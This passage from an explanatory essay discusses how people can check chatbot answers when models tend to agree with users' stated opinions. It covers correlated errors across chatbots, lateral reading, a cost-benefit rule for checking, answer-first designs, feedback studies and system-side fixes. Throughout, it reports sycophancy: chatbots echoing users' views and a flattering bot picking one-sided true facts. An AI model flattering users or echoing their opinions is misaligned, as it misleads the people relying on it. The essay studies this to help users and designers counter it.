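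Even models with unrelated errors can repeat the same mistake if the user gives both the same opinion. Suppose the user is right 60% of the time, and each model echoes the user on its own random half of the questions. When both models agree with the user, the user is right 77% of the time, compared with 96% if neither model echoed. Pasting the same opinionated message into two chatbots therefore makes the user's opinion and the two replies look like three independent judgments when they are not.

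These examples use questions with only two possible answers. When a question has many, such as a date or a sum, two models with unrelated errors will rarely give the same wrong answer, so a match is stronger evidence that the answer is right.

Few people seem to check answers by comparing chatbots anyway. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, it was one of the least common methods, and looking for more information online was the most common.

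### Independent sources and the cost of checking

When professional fact-checkers come across an unfamiliar website, they leave it to find out what others say about it instead of studying the page closely. Herzog and Hertwig describe training in this habit, called lateral reading, as an effective boost against online misinformation. Lateral reading suits an environment where sources have reputations and other people have written about them.

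A chatbot's reputation is a poor guide to a particular reply, so the user has to check the claim itself or the reputation of a source the chatbot cites. A source that the chatbot selected can be genuine and still one-sided, like the true facts the flattering bot chose in the simulations. Searching with the chatbot's wording may repeat the slant. A user told that a supplement improves memory should search for trials of the supplement rather than for "supplement improves memory".

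Nobody can check everything, which is why Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tie the effort to the stakes. A check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal this, L the loss from acting on the error and c the cost of the check. Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong and a five-minute check always finds the error. Checking pays if acting on a wrong answer would waste more than 100 minutes. If the user has stated a mistaken view and one answer in four is wrong, the threshold falls to 20 minutes.

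People should check a chatbot's answers more when the stakes are higher and after revealing an opinion, especially if the chatbot agreed with it. A rule based on a model's average error rate wouldn't account for the effect of revealing an opinion, because the users most likely to receive a wrong answer often don't know that their own view is wrong.

About 39% of people in the survey said an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. In the experiment, people rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about plants or physics. But those who saw a confidence indicator gave lower ratings to right and wrong medical answers alike. High stakes can make people more cautious, but they still need a way to find the errors.

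### Answering first and learning from the results

Another proposed design makes users write down an answer before they see the chatbot's. This preserves a judgment that the chatbot hasn't influenced, and users can look more closely where the two answers differ. It works only if users know enough for their own answers to be informative. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues list it among the designs that researchers should test.

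Having users answer first could backfire with an adaptive chatbot, because a design that sends the first answer to the model gives it an opinion to copy. The user should write the answer where the model can't read it.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) argues that how people combine their own judgment with the AI's matters more than how accurate either is alone. Several of its clinical case studies show what it calls a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system leads people to contribute less, so they have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. Writing an answer before seeing the AI's might prevent this, provided people don't then discard their own.

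Practice could teach people when to keep their own answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. An earlier analysis had found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the studies included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case, and a typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

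Berger and colleagues measured how far the combination beat the better of the two, in standard deviations.

| Condition | Combined performance compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | +0.12 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 |

Only the −0.31 estimate is clearly different from zero. The pattern still fits the feedback prediction, because an explanation is another cue, and people can't learn how useful a cue is unless they find out which answers were right. In three studies with detailed records, people learned to follow an AI system that outperformed them only when they had informative signals.

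None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the pattern. Jones and colleagues did randomly assign feedback, and it strongly affected whom people trusted. But their last question showed that what people learn from practice can mislead them once the assistant's behaviour changes.

### Changing users or changing systems

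Herzog and Hertwig argue for teaching users skills as a first line of defence, because regulation is often slow and commercial environments change quickly. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues add that companies may not cooperate, and that many developers release models outside any one regulator's reach. A person who has learned to ask open questions can do so with any chatbot, including one whose maker wants it to flatter users.

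But boosts only work for people who are able and willing to use them, and may widen the gap between those people and everyone else. Herzog and Hertwig also warn that companies can use education to shift the blame. The fossil fuel lobby, for example, promoted the personal carbon footprint, which drew attention away from regulating the industry's emissions. A chatbot company could likewise tell people to check every answer while still training its model on their approval.

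Changing the system helps people who don't notice a problem or have no energy to deal with it. After their trial of warnings, Ibrahim and colleagues favour this approach and suggest chatbots that present several perspectives or ask questions before taking a side. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a trade-off between confidence and competence in moral reasoning with AI, and they also recommend "calibrated friction" for personal decisions. Leung and Urminsky changed people's beliefs more by giving them broader answers than by prompting them to take into account how narrow their searches were.

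Because the company controls these designs, it can withdraw one that makes its product less popular, and users may never find out. Automatic rewording can also change what someone meant, as UK AISI acknowledges, and a person who writes "I believe I'm a failure" doesn't need the chatbot to assess impartially whether that's true.

For factual questions, the evidence favours changing the system before trying to change users' habits, because rewording the question changed replies a lot, while warnings did little to reduce the influence of a flattering reply. The choice is less clear for personal decisions, where nobody can define a neutral reply and a friend's opinion may be the only independent check. UK AISI's simpler design could also combine both approaches. It prints the reworded question in quotation marks before the answer, so users would see their own opinions turned into questions every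 day. A trial could measure whether users start phrasing their opinions as questions themselves, and whether they still do so with a chatbot that lacks the feature.
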